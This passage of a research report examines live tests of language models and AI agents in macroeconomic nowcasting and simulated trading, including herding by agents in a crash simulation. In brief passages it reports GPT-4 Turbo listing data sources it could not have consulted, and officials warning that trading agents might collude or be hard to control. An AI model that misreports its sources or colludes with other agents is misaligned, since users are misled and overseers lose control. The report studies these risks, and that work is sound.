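| Months forecast | GPT-4 Turbo's squared error | Cleveland Fed's squared error | Ratio | GPT-4 Turbo wrong on direction | Cleveland Fed wrong on direction |
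|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, before the cutoff | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024, after the cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025, live | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

A ratio above 1 means that GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the Cleveland Fed, although the note under the researchers' table is wrong on this point. The ratios rose mainly because the Cleveland Fed's error fell. Inflation was much steadier after April 2023 and therefore easier to forecast, and the Cleveland Fed's typical error shrank from about 0.31 points to 0.13. GPT-4 Turbo's error did not improve. It was 0.47 before the cutoff and 0.48 in the following year. The model also predicted the direction of change no better than chance.

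The test on past months after the cutoff led to the same conclusion as the live test, so a researcher who knew the cutoff could have reached it without waiting a year.

The model's long-range forecasts hardly changed during the live test. Forecasts made four months apart started at about the same level and followed nearly parallel paths over the next year. This is unsurprising because the request contained the date but no economic data, and the model's parameters stayed the same. Its nowcast for June 2025 was in effect a forecast made 26 months earlier. The request did include "Jan2024: 3.2%" as a format example, and Alam and colleagues could not rule out that the model treated it as data.

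An outcome can leak into a test on past dates. For example, 8.6% appeared in 17.5% of the forecasts dated May 2021 for inflation in May 2022, although inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. The actual figure was 8.53% in the revised data that Alam and colleagues used. A researcher who checked only a few answers might have missed the leak, because most of them were not 8.6%.

GPT-4 Turbo also listed its sources, such as official price data and forecasts from financial institutions, although it could not look anything up. Alam and colleagues found no significant correlation between the sources it listed and its forecasts.

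### Agents with web search

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test called LiveMacroEval. Four agents, running on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, searched the web and made hourly nowcasts of sixteen US indicators, including GDP, inflation, retail sales, employment and house building. The official figures came out between 1 December 2025 and 5 May 2026. The main benchmark was the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists just before each release.

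Errors in different units are hard to add up, so Zhao and colleagues weighted each indicator by how much it moves share prices. Their LiveMacro Score takes four steps:

surprise = (official figure − consensus) / *s*

predicted surprise = (nowcast − consensus) / *s*

predicted price move = *b* × predicted surprise

score = (*C* − *M*) / (*C* + *M*)

Here *s* is the usual size of a surprise in that indicator, and *b* is the average effect of a surprise of that size on S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the share index. Zhao and colleagues estimated *b* from the first step and 2,163 past releases. *M* is the sum, over all releases, of the squared differences between the agent's predicted price moves and the actual moves from five minutes before each release to thirty minutes after. *C* is the same sum for the consensus, whose predicted move is always zero. A score of 0 means the agent did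 as well as the consensus, and a positive score means it did better.

For inflation, *b* is about −0.11%. Suppose the consensus is 3.0%, *s* is 0.1 points, the official figure is 3.2% and share prices fall by 0.20%. An agent with a nowcast of 3.1% predicts a fall of 0.11%. *C* is 0.20² = 0.040 and *M* is 0.09² = 0.008, so the score is 0.032 / 0.048, or about +0.66. An agent with a nowcast of 2.9% predicts a rise of 0.11%, so *M* is 0.31² = 0.096 and the score is about −0.41.

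| System | LiveMacro Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 |
| Simple statistical forecast from past values | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 |

GPT-5's score means its squared error was about 0.8% smaller than the consensus's, a difference too small to distinguish from a tie. When Zhao and colleagues used the median of each agent's nowcasts on the day before the release instead of the last one, GPT-5 scored −0.017, also close to a tie.

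An agent that copied the consensus would score exactly 0, so a tie is impressive only if the agent reached its forecasts independently. Zhao and colleagues argue that agents could not find the Bloomberg consensus on the open web. But in a later experiment they took it from the public website Investing.com, which GPT-5 also cited. Their direct tests for copying are more convincing. The agents' last nowcasts differed from the consensus by a median of 0.42 times the usual surprise, and the gap did not shrink as the release approached. GPT-5's large revisions also did not cluster around the regional Federal Reserve banks' updates.

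### Inflation, retail sales and turning points

Consumer price inflation, retail sales and the PCE price index (the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation) account for 87% of the average agent's shortfall against the consensus. The consensus left little room for improvement on inflation because it was within 0.1 points of the official figure for consumer prices in four of five months and exactly right on the PCE index in four of five. The average agent beat the consensus on only four of the sixteen indicators: a survey of manufacturers, industrial production, building permits and sales of existing homes.

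All four agents also missed sharp reversals. The table gives changes from the previous month in 2026.

| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4% | −0.5% | +1.7% |
| Bloomberg consensus | −1.2% | +0.1% | +1.4% |
| GPT-5 | −0.50% | +0.30% | +0.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25% | +0.19% | +0.60% |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50% | +0.20% | +0.60% |
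| Qwen3-80B | +0.89% | +0.15% | +0.60% |

Zhao and colleagues say the agents made these errors because they followed the recent trend. The economists also missed the fall in industrial production, but they came much closer on the other two.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated betting at Polymarket prices. Every hour, they staked $1 on the range that contained each forecaster's latest nowcast. For the February and March inflation figures, bets based on the Cleveland Fed's nowcasts returned 91.5%, and those based on the consensus returned 44.2%. Bets based on Qwen3-80B's nowcasts returned 11.2% and those based on Qwen3-235B's returned 1.0%, while bets based on GPT-5's lost 40.2% and those based on Claude's lost 72.0%.

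The agents did better on GDP. All four made money, and three beat the Atlanta Fed's widely followed nowcast. However, every GDP bet depended on the same figure, growth in the first quarter of 2026, so even the 1,423 bets that GPT-5 placed in its March window provide evidence about only one outcome.

### One agent or several

From 9 July to 7 August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a different design would help. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, with an add-on for financial analysis, and as a group of agents. In the group, one agent gathered an estimate for each indicator, another checked the numbers independently, and a coordinator reconciled the two. GPT-5, working alone, nowcast the same releases.

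| System | LiveMacro Score | Average size of predicted surprise | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | −0.080 | 0.97 | 38% |
| Claude with the add-on | −0.055 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Group of Claude agents | +0.020 | 0.26 | 54% |
| GPT-5 alone | −0.118 | 0.81 | 54% |

Actual surprises averaged 0.62 times their usual size, so the single agents strayed too far from the consensus. GPT-5 was right about the direction as often as the group was, but lost by predicting surprises about three times as large. The mathematics of the score explains why. Let *k* be the size of the predicted price moves relative to the actual ones, and *c* the correlation between the two. The agent's squared error, as a multiple of the consensus's, is

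1 + *k*² − 2*kc*

This is below 1 only if *k* is less than 2*c*, so an agent with a low correlation *c* should stay close to the consensus. The group met the condition, with a *k* of 0.10 and a *c* of 0.25. Claude alone had a *k* of 0.34 and a *c* of −0.08, and no forecaster with a negative *c* can beat the consensus.

Reconciling two estimates may have produced the smaller departures, since the result usually falls between them. But the evidence covers only one month. The group's lead over Claude alone was not statistically significant when nowcasts were compared with share prices (95% interval −0.093 to +0.209), though it was when they were compared with the surprises in the official figures. The group also took about fifteen minutes per run.

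The second measure also helps in interpreting GPT-5's earlier tie. Share prices move for many reasons besides the published figure, and these other movements add to both *C* and *M* and pull the score towards zero. Claude alone scored −0.080 on share prices but −0.404 on the surprises themselves, and GPT-5 scored −0.118 and −0.267. A model can therefore have a LiveMacro Score close to the consensus even when its nowcasts are clearly worse.

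### Responding to news in April 2026

Hourly nowcasts show when an agent changes its estimate. Rising energy costs pushed US inflation to 3.3% in March 2026, a figure published on 10 April. The table shows how the agents' estimates approached that figure.

| Agent | Median nowcast, 2–7 April | Last nowcast before the release | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50% | 3.30% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65% | 3.42% | +0.12 |
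| Qwen3-235B | 3.10% | 3.20% | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65% | 2.70% | −0.60 |

GPT-5's nowcasts jumped to around 3% on 8 April, when two reports came out. At 10:30 a.m. Eastern time, a government report showed that gasoline stocks had fallen by 1.589 million barrels, more than the 1.4 million analysts expected. At 2 p.m. the Federal Reserve published minutes in which officials warned that inflation might be higher than forecast. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the size of the revision was reasonable. Gasoline makes up about 2.9% of the price index, so a 0.3-point increase in the inflation nowcast implies an increase of 0.3 / 0.0289, or about 10.4 points, in the estimate of gasoline inflation. Gasoline prices had risen 18.9% over the year.

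That makes the size of the revision plausible, but the explanation rests on timing, because Zhao and colleagues did not record what each agent searched for in a given hour. The reports also seem a weak reason for a change of this size, since March was over by 8 April and drivers had been paying the higher prices for weeks. The Cleveland Fed's model, which uses gasoline prices directly, pointed to inflation of at least 2.8% in all 128 hours of betting on the March figure. GPT-5 lost $86.50 of the $128 it staked over the same hours. Its last nowcast was exactly right, but its nowcasts from a few days earlier would have badly misled a user.

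Qwen3-80B's nowcasts barely moved, even though it could search the web too. They also varied the least from hour to hour, which a user might have mistaken for confidence. They stayed close to the 2.6% rate of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Inflation is the only indicator that both tested, and in each study the Cleveland Fed forecast it better than every model. GPT-5 tied with the economists on an average over sixteen indicators, and the score used tends to stay near zero.

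The forecast horizon explains little of the difference between the two studies' results, because the ratios from Alam and colleagues also come from nowcasts. They found that year-ahead forecasts barely changed, but LiveMacroEval tested only nowcasts. These studies therefore don't show whether agents with web search forecast next year's inflation any better.

The difference in test periods does not explain the agents' better results either. Inflation was steady during GPT-4 Turbo's live test, which should have suited a model whose forecasts hardly changed, while the agents faced a jump in energy prices. However, the steady months raised GPT-4 Turbo's ratio, because the Cleveland Fed's errors were very small then.

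Web search probably matters a great deal, since GPT-4 Turbo had no data from the previous year or two. But when Alam and colleagues added the top ten Bing results for their request, the forecasts moved more without becoming clearly more accurate. They did not publish the numbers for this test. The agents in LiveMacroEval, by contrast, chose their own searches and could make several for each nowcast.

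A newer model seems to gain more from searching. In FINDEEPFORECAST, GPT-5 got more than three times as many scheduled figures right with search as without. Some models still rely on old information even when they can search. Qwen3-235B kept its unemployment nowcast at 3.9% for two months while the actual rate was 4.3% to 4.4%.

The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of current data and models that can use it. Neither study ran an older and a newer model on the same releases, each with and without search, a comparison that could separate the two factors.

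### Other live evidence from 2026

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasts on economic series, share prices, armed conflicts and other subjects. It compares models with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led on questions taken from prediction markets. Their Brier score was 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome an 80% chance would score 0.040.

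The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later reported that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, and that one, from the developer Cassi, ranked above their median forecast on market questions.

Good Judgment disputes the comparison, though it sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. This is a fair objection to a general claim of parity. The ranking also pools many subjects, so a system could match superforecasters overall and still be worse at forecasting inflation or growth.

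### Conditions the live studies have not covered

Neither study's live period included a recession or a banking crisis in the United States. The nearest evidence is the agents' poor record on sudden reversals. In a recession, output, orders and employment may all start falling within a few months, so agents that follow the recent trend could be wrong about many indicators at once. Economists sometimes correct their forecasts after a structural break, but neither study tested whether models can.

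Both studies also cover only the United States and a short period. LiveMacroEval's first period contained about five releases of each monthly indicator, and Alam and colleagues had fourteen months of live inflation data. Zhao and colleagues plan to keep LiveMacroEval running, so it could add models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each would start with no record and gain only about twelve inflation results a year.

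## How can a test cover an event that has not happened?

Researchers cannot wait for a recession to test each new language model. Bank supervisors have the same problem with financial crises, so they invent a crisis and estimate its effect on each bank.

### How supervisors test banks

In a stress test, the supervisor writes a scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third. The banks estimate their losses, and the supervisor checks whether enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs those losses, would remain.

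Take an invented bank with £100 billion of loans and £12 billion of capital. In the scenario, 5% of its loans default and the bank recovers 40% of the money, so it loses

£100 billion × 5% × 60% = £3 billion

If a bank would have £9 billion of capital left after the recession in the test, and the minimum is £7 billion, it passes. The recession need not resemble any past one, and nobody has to estimate how likely it is. Supervisors look for a scenario that is "severe but plausible", because they would learn nothing from a mild one and every bank would fail an absurdly harsh one. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) lists each bank's results in that year's test.

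Testing banks one at a time misses the losses that firms cause one another, for example when several sell the same assets at once and push the price down. The Bank of England therefore also runs system-wide scenarios. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes the current one, the second of its kind, due to finish in 2027. It examines how a deep global recession would spread through private markets, where companies raise money outside the public exchanges, to asset managers, other investors and banks.

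The method's known weakness is that someone has to imagine the scenario. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 combined a deep recession with interest rates near zero. Rates rose quickly instead, which cut the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds and helped set off the run of March 2023. The 2022 test did not include that bank, but including it would not have exposed the problem, because bonds gain value when rates fall.

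A reverse stress test depends less on imagination because it starts from the bank's failure. The invented bank falls below its minimum once it loses more than £5 billion, which happens when the default rate passes 5 / (100 × 0.6), or 8.3%. Its managers then ask what could cause so many defaults. They may still overlook the true cause, but they know how large a shock to look for.

### Regulators' plans for AI

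The Bank of England has so far treated AI in its scenarios mainly as a cause of economic trouble. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (March 2026) reported a plan to model a shock in which AI destroys jobs and businesses and borrowers default. The current system-wide scenario also includes a fall in the value of AI companies. Such tests can show whether banks would survive an AI-driven slump, but not how an AI agent would trade during one.

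Members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee asked for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests were valuable and wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber security tests. It was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations to learn when AI agents in the same market would trade alike (herding) and so deepen a crisis. These simulations come closest to testing the AI systems themselves, but Breeden gave no results.

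Officials' warnings became more specific during the year. In June, Breeden said that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). At a conference the same day, Breeden called for stress tests of disruptions that hit many firms at once (Central Banking, *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that agents might collude, or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers that markets depend on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

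The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cited recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are hard to control, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee also examined how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for the Bank's next system-wide scenario, but Claims Journal reported in October that the Bank had not made a decision.

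Breeden notes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, made sound practices for firms that use AI a priority in 2026. That work concerns guidance, not a stress test. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, 13 questions about herding by AI trading agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) mentions the letter as a reason for its simulation of such agents.

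### What one bad day would cost

A supervisor can use a bank's current holdings to estimate how much it would lose. The same calculation works for a trading agent when the market moves too fast for the agent to react, because its loss is then the size of its position multiplied by the move.

In Elm Wealth's experiment, described in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (Bell, Haghani and White, 2026), Claude beat human players in 76% of about 200 sessions. Players saw the next day's front page, without any mention of market moves. They could then bet on or against the S&P 500 and US government bonds, using borrowed money, before the reported events took place. The game therefore tested whether a player could work out how markets would respond to known news. It covered 15 days, one for each year from 2008 to 2022.

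The largest share move on those days was 3.51%, so the game did not show what happens in a crash. The table applies a 9% move in the wrong direction to each model's average bet on shares. Bell and colleagues ran the game with standard models and versions that reason for longer, and again after telling the models to read Elm's book on how much to invest.

| Model | Standard version: bet and loss | Longer reasoning: bet and loss | After the book: bet and loss |
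|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.9 times capital, 62% | 6.1 times, 55% | 1.1 times, 10% |
| Claude | 10.8 times capital, 97% | 5.2 times, 47% | 1.7 times, 15% |
| Gemini | 11.7 times capital, 105% | 14.6 times, 131% | 3.3 times, 30% |
| Grok | 11.9 times capital, 107% | Not available | 2.2 times, 20% |

A trader who loses more than 100% owes money. Since 2000, moves of more than 9% have occurred on seven days, about one trading day in 950. Most were in October 2008 and March 2020, so a backtest on a calm decade could easily contain none.

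Smaller moves had already caused large losses. On the first of the 15 days, shares rose 2.70% and bonds fell 0.81%. Claude's bets averaged 11 times its capital against shares and 8 times its capital on bonds, so it lost 11 × 2.70% + 8 × 0.81%, or about 36% of its money. The same calculation gives losses of about 49% for Gemini and 53% for Grok.

Large bets can also ruin a trader whose average trade makes money. Over repeated rounds, wealth grows at roughly the average return minus half the variance. The longer-reasoning Gemini earned an average of 8.3% a day with a standard deviation of 53.3%, so its growth rate was about

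0.083 − 0.533² / 2 = −0.059

or a loss of about 6% a day, which over 15 days adds up to about 60%. It actually finished with 47% less than it started with. Bell and colleagues estimate that a typical wealthy investor, even one as skilled as Claude, should accept a daily standard deviation of 7.5% to 15%. The standard models ran between 19% and 39%.

The book sharply reduced the models' bets, but they predicted the direction of prices about as well as before. Their caution therefore depended on what the user told them to read, and nobody tested whether it would last through months of trading.

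The 76% figure is weak evidence about safety because the human players had nothing real at stake, borrowed even more than the models and went bust in about a fifth of the games. The figure also doesn't seem to come mainly from memory, although the models' training data cover all 15 days. Bell and colleagues gave the models no market data and checked the reasoning of every model except Grok for signs of cheating. The standard Claude was right on about 61% of its bets, far less often than a model that recalled each day's prices would be.

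### Changing a real event

To show what an agent would do in a crisis that lasts for weeks, a test has to make the agent trade through one. Multiplying a position by a price move does not show this. The easiest way to build such a test is to change a real event enough that the agent can no longer answer from memory.

Wang and Saxena found that changing two words in a message from a past event can greatly change a model's response. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly fell. Wang and Saxena gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same message while it held a position in a share. It sold in 28% of cases, and 98 of the 116 replies in which it did not sell mentioned the hack or called the message a hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. A researcher who used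 only the original message would have concluded that the model judges doubtful news well, when it had mostly recognised a famous case.

GPT-5.6 Luna was more careful. It chose to hold in 318 of 324 decisions about this message and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and nearly always cited the need for confirmation. This weakness therefore varies between models, so testing one model is no substitute for testing another.

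*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changed prices instead of words. It gave 12 models four versions of historical cryptocurrency prices: one unaltered, one with random noise, one with distorted trends, and one with false signals aimed at common trading rules. Models earned up to 100 points for return, Sharpe ratio, share of winning trades and small drawdowns.

Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 on every version. That looks like robustness, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded, or bought once and held, so changes in the data had nothing to affect. They did not report trade counts, which would settle the question. (Their abstract gives the figure as eight of 13 models.)

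The other five models scored higher on average and seem to have traded actively. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, had the best score on the unaltered prices, 62.7, but only 34.2 once Yuan and colleagues added noise. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 stayed near 47 throughout. GPT-4o did better with false signals (49.1) than without them (43.1), which is hard to explain by skill and suggests that chance played a large part. The cryptocurrency section had only six tasks, so differences of a few points mean little, though Gemma's fall of 28 points is harder to dismiss.

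TraderBench shows why a stress test needs an unstressed score for comparison. An agent that does nothing will score the same when the data get worse, so researchers should give credit for stability only to agents that did something useful in normal conditions.

### Inventing a whole market

Changed prices still follow a real market's path. A simulator can create a new path, together with news that no model has read.

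Emmanoulopoulos, Olby and colleagues (2025), in *To Trade or Not to Trade*, tested seven models in a simulator from Simudyne, which employs three of the four researchers. The simulator generated an alternative history of the S&P 500 for the first half of 2023, with the statistical properties of real prices. Language models wrote news stories to match the price changes, including ones about a cyberattack on financial infrastructure and a blocked merger between drug companies. Each agent started with $1,000 and read the news each day before deciding whether to buy, sell or hold.

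Buy-and-hold lost $99. Given only the news, the seven models lost between $12 and $113, and six of them lost less than buy-and-hold. But all seven did worse than holding cash, which is harder to beat than buy-and-hold in a falling market.

Emmanoulopoulos and colleagues then had each model fit an equation to past prices and use it to estimate the risk of large losses. With these estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained $53 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet $45. GPT-4o mini made a smaller profit, below the risk-free rate. DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini lost more than before, o3-mini lost less, and Llama 3.3 failed to produce a working equation.

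The researchers conclude that risk estimates improve trading and that the improvement does not depend on memory. The test does remove memory of the outcome, but it followed only one simulated path for six months. Over six months, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, nearly as large as the gap of about 1.6 between buy-and-hold (−1.09) and the best model (0.47). The researchers could have run hundreds of paths, which is the main advantage of a simulator over history.

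Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, used that advantage by generating 120 markets that varied in their trends, volatility and frequency of sudden jumps. The agent was a set of fixed rules, not a language model. It bought assets whose prices had been rising, took news signals into account and limited its holdings of any one asset. The table compares the agent with buy-and-hold.

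| | All 120 markets | 30 crisis markets |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in return | 15.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | 12.2 to 18.4 | −4.6 to 14.4 |
| Markets in which the agent earned more | 84% | 60% |
| Average reduction in maximum drawdown | 24.3 points | 19.9 points |
| Markets in which its drawdown was smaller | 98% | 93% |

In crisis markets, the gain in return was not statistically significant (p = 0.288), but the agent still avoided much of the fall. An average over all 120 markets would not have shown the difference.

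Xue could generate more crises. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 26.5 points per crisis market, so detecting a true gain of 4.9 points with 80% power would take (2.80 × 26.5 / 4.9)², or about 230 markets, which a computer can produce quickly. A historian cannot add to the 164 banking crises since 1970, which came in waves and so are not independent cases.

But simulating more crises makes the results more precise only for the simulator's markets. In a smaller set of Xue's simulated markets, the agent returned 42.6% when it used price trends alone and 5.3% when it used news signals alone. The simulator evidently produced trends that lasted long enough for a rule that buys rising assets to profit from them. On real prices of the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ethereum from May 2021 to May 2026, the agent returned slightly less than buy-and-hold (13.6% against 14.3%), but its drawdown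 was still smaller (37% against 63%). The finding that the agent reduces losses is therefore more believable than the finding that it raises returns.

A simulator fitted to real data is limited by what those data contain. Emmanoulopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their equations are unlikely to describe a shock such as the pandemic if the past prices contain nothing like it. Their invented news included a major cyberattack, but the simulated prices kept the statistical properties of past prices. An agent that traded well through the simulated attack has therefore handled unfamiliar news, but only a familiar kind of price movement.

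### When many agents trade at once

In all these tests, the agent's orders leave the market unchanged, apart from trading costs. That simplification is reasonable for one small account, but not if thousands of accounts run on the same few models and sell at the same moment, a possibility that worries the Bank of England.

Wang and Saxena built a simulated market to measure this effect. FARSIGHT, their framework for rating trading agents, appeared in September 2026. They first gave three models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash) 108 market situations, repeated each situation three times, and recorded whether the model bought, sold or held. The situations differed in the recent price change, whether the agent's position was already losing money, and whether there was bad news about the company.

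The models responded differently to falling prices. After a 6% fall without any news, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases if its position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation but also bought after falls when its position was new. Luna never traded on price changes alone.

The simulated market has one share, worth $100, and runs for an hour. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every four minutes, using the probabilities measured for its model. Four minutes is roughly how long TradingAgents, the system of role-playing agents, takes to reach a decision. Other traders know the share's true value. For every dollar that the price falls below $100, they buy 80 shares a second. The price therefore settles where

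fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

Wang and Saxena imitated the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour, by simulating a large seller that sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. That is 733 shares a second, which gives a fall of 9.2% at one percentage point for every 80 shares a second. They then added agents and averaged the deepest fall over 50 runs.

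| Agents in the market | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| 800 | 23.7% | 11.6% | 9.2% |

Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares. If they all sold within one four-minute cycle, they would add 500 shares a second and deepen the fall to about 15%. The simulated fall with DeepSeek agents was larger because the simulation makes each sale move the price further when the market is volatile, as happened in 2010. When Wang and Saxena removed that feature, the fall was 13.4%.

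The headline result, a crash nearly twice as deep, thus applies to one model of the three. It is also an estimate from nine answers per situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents ranged from 15.8% to 18.1%. They also changed the market and the agents one feature at a time:

| Setting | Fall with no agents | Fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting, DeepSeek agents | 9.2% | 17.3% |
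| Agents decide every minute | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Agents decide at different speeds | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Agents run on a mix of the three models | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Half as many traders who know the true value | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as many traders who know the true value | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Exchange pauses trading after sharp moves | 9.2% | 12.9% |

The agents deepened the crash in every setting, by at least 3.5 points, but the amount varied widely. Faster agents did the most harm, because their sales reached the market before other traders could absorb them. Groups of agents that differed in speed or model did less harm. But variety among models may be hard to achieve in practice. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten language-model forecasters together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

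Bad news had a more uniform effect. After a single unsourced report of an investigation into the company, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two models sold in all of them, nearly always the whole position. With 400 agents all running the same model, whichever it was, the price fell by nearly 10%. The same report barely moved the price in a market without agents. An owner who tested one agent by itself might see the selling as sensible caution, because the damage appears only when hundreds of agents sell together.

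Wang and Saxena also rated 15 published designs for trading agents, including FinMem and FinAgent. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and none of the seven designs with public code enforced a loss limit outside the model. Commercial services may have controls that these academic designs lack. In the simulation, a simple rule that froze new orders after a sharp fall brought the crash back to 9.2%, whichever model the agents used.

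A control that protects one account can harm the market. When every simulated agent had an automatic order to sell after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the 3% mark, and they sold too. Halting the agents at the same loss did not cause these collapses.

The simulated crash is probably too mild in one respect, because the other traders always know that the share is worth $100 and keep buying until the price recovers. In 2008, few buyers knew what mortgage securities were worth, and many could not borrow the money to buy them. On the other hand, 400 agents with $30,000 each matter only in a thinly traded share. Wang and Saxena found that the number of agents needed to cause a crash after the false report rose in proportion to the market's depth. When the market was five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents, about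 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood had reported.

### How much one passed scenario proves

An agent can pass one scenario and fail another that looks almost the same. Suppose an agent sells all its shares after a 10% fall and then stays in cash. The table shows how it would do in three invented crises, ignoring trading costs.

| Scenario | Buy-and-hold | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shares fall 30% over a month and stay there | −30% | −10% |
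| Shares fall 30% over a month, then recover fully | 0% | −10% |
| Shares fall 30% overnight and stay there | −30% | −30% |

A researcher who tested only the slow fall without a recovery would conclude that the agent works. With a recovery, the agent does worse than an investor who did nothing. In the overnight crash, its rule makes no difference because it has no chance to sell on the way down. All three crises are the same size, so a useful description of a scenario also includes how fast prices fall and whether they recover.

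Passes in a designer's scenarios cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, as passes on real crises can, because the scenarios are not a random sample of the cases the agent will face. The formula used for real crises would limit the rate to 5% after 59 passes without a failure. But passing 59 variations on the 2008 crash would show almost nothing about how the agent would handle a period of high inflation. Failures are easier to interpret, because one collapse in a plausible scenario shows a fault even if nobody knows how likely the scenario is.

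Scenarios also become outdated, because agents change the markets they trade in. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) calls this effect reflexivity and lists it among the obstacles to testing AI for investment. An advantage in information or technology can fade once others have it, just as market patterns fade after they are published. If one agent in a simulated crisis reads the news faster than everyone else, the simulation would overstate the agent's gains in a real market where its rivals used the same model.

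Designers can include some of this by varying the number of agents, their models and their speed, as Wang and Saxena did. To choose realistic values, a supervisor would need to know how many agents trade a given share, which models they run on and how often they make trading decisions. That would require combining brokers' records of orders with model providers' records of requests.

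## Can models adapt when conditions change?

A test can show how an agent behaves in a crash, but its owner also needs to know how it will perform in the conditions that follow. Adapting requires noticing that something has changed, updating the forecast, and limiting the damage in the meantime, and a system can do one of these well and fail at the others. If inflation settles at 6% after years at 2%, an economist might notice after two high readings, take months to produce a better equation, and tell clients to rely less on the old one until then.

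### What a rolling window can do

Economists often update a forecast by using only recent data, a method they call a rolling window. Suppose that inflation jumps from 2% to 6% and stays there. Three months later, a 24-month average contains 21 old readings and three new ones:

(21 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 24 = 2.5%

Three months after a rate rises from 2% to 6% and stays there, its six-month average is 4%, because it covers three months at each rate. That average reaches 6% after another three months, while the 24-month average takes another 21.

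The short window is also noisier. If each reading has variance *s*² around the true level, an average of *n* readings has variance *s*²/*n*, so the six-month average has four times the variance of the 24-month one. The table shows the expected squared error of each average three months after jumps of different sizes, if monthly readings have a standard deviation of one point.

| Size of the jump | 24-month average | Six-month average |
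|---|---|---|
| No jump | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 points | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1 point | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 4 points | 12.29 | 4.17 |

The long window is better in calm times and the short one is much better after a large jump, but the forecaster has to choose before knowing which case applies. One solution is to switch to the short window when a reading is more than two standard deviations above the old average. This rule detects a four-point jump in the first month 98% of the time, but takes about six months on average to detect a one-point jump. It gives a false alarm about once every 44 calm months. Lowering the threshold to one standard deviation shortens detection of the one-point jump to about two months, but then one calm month in six gives a false alarm.

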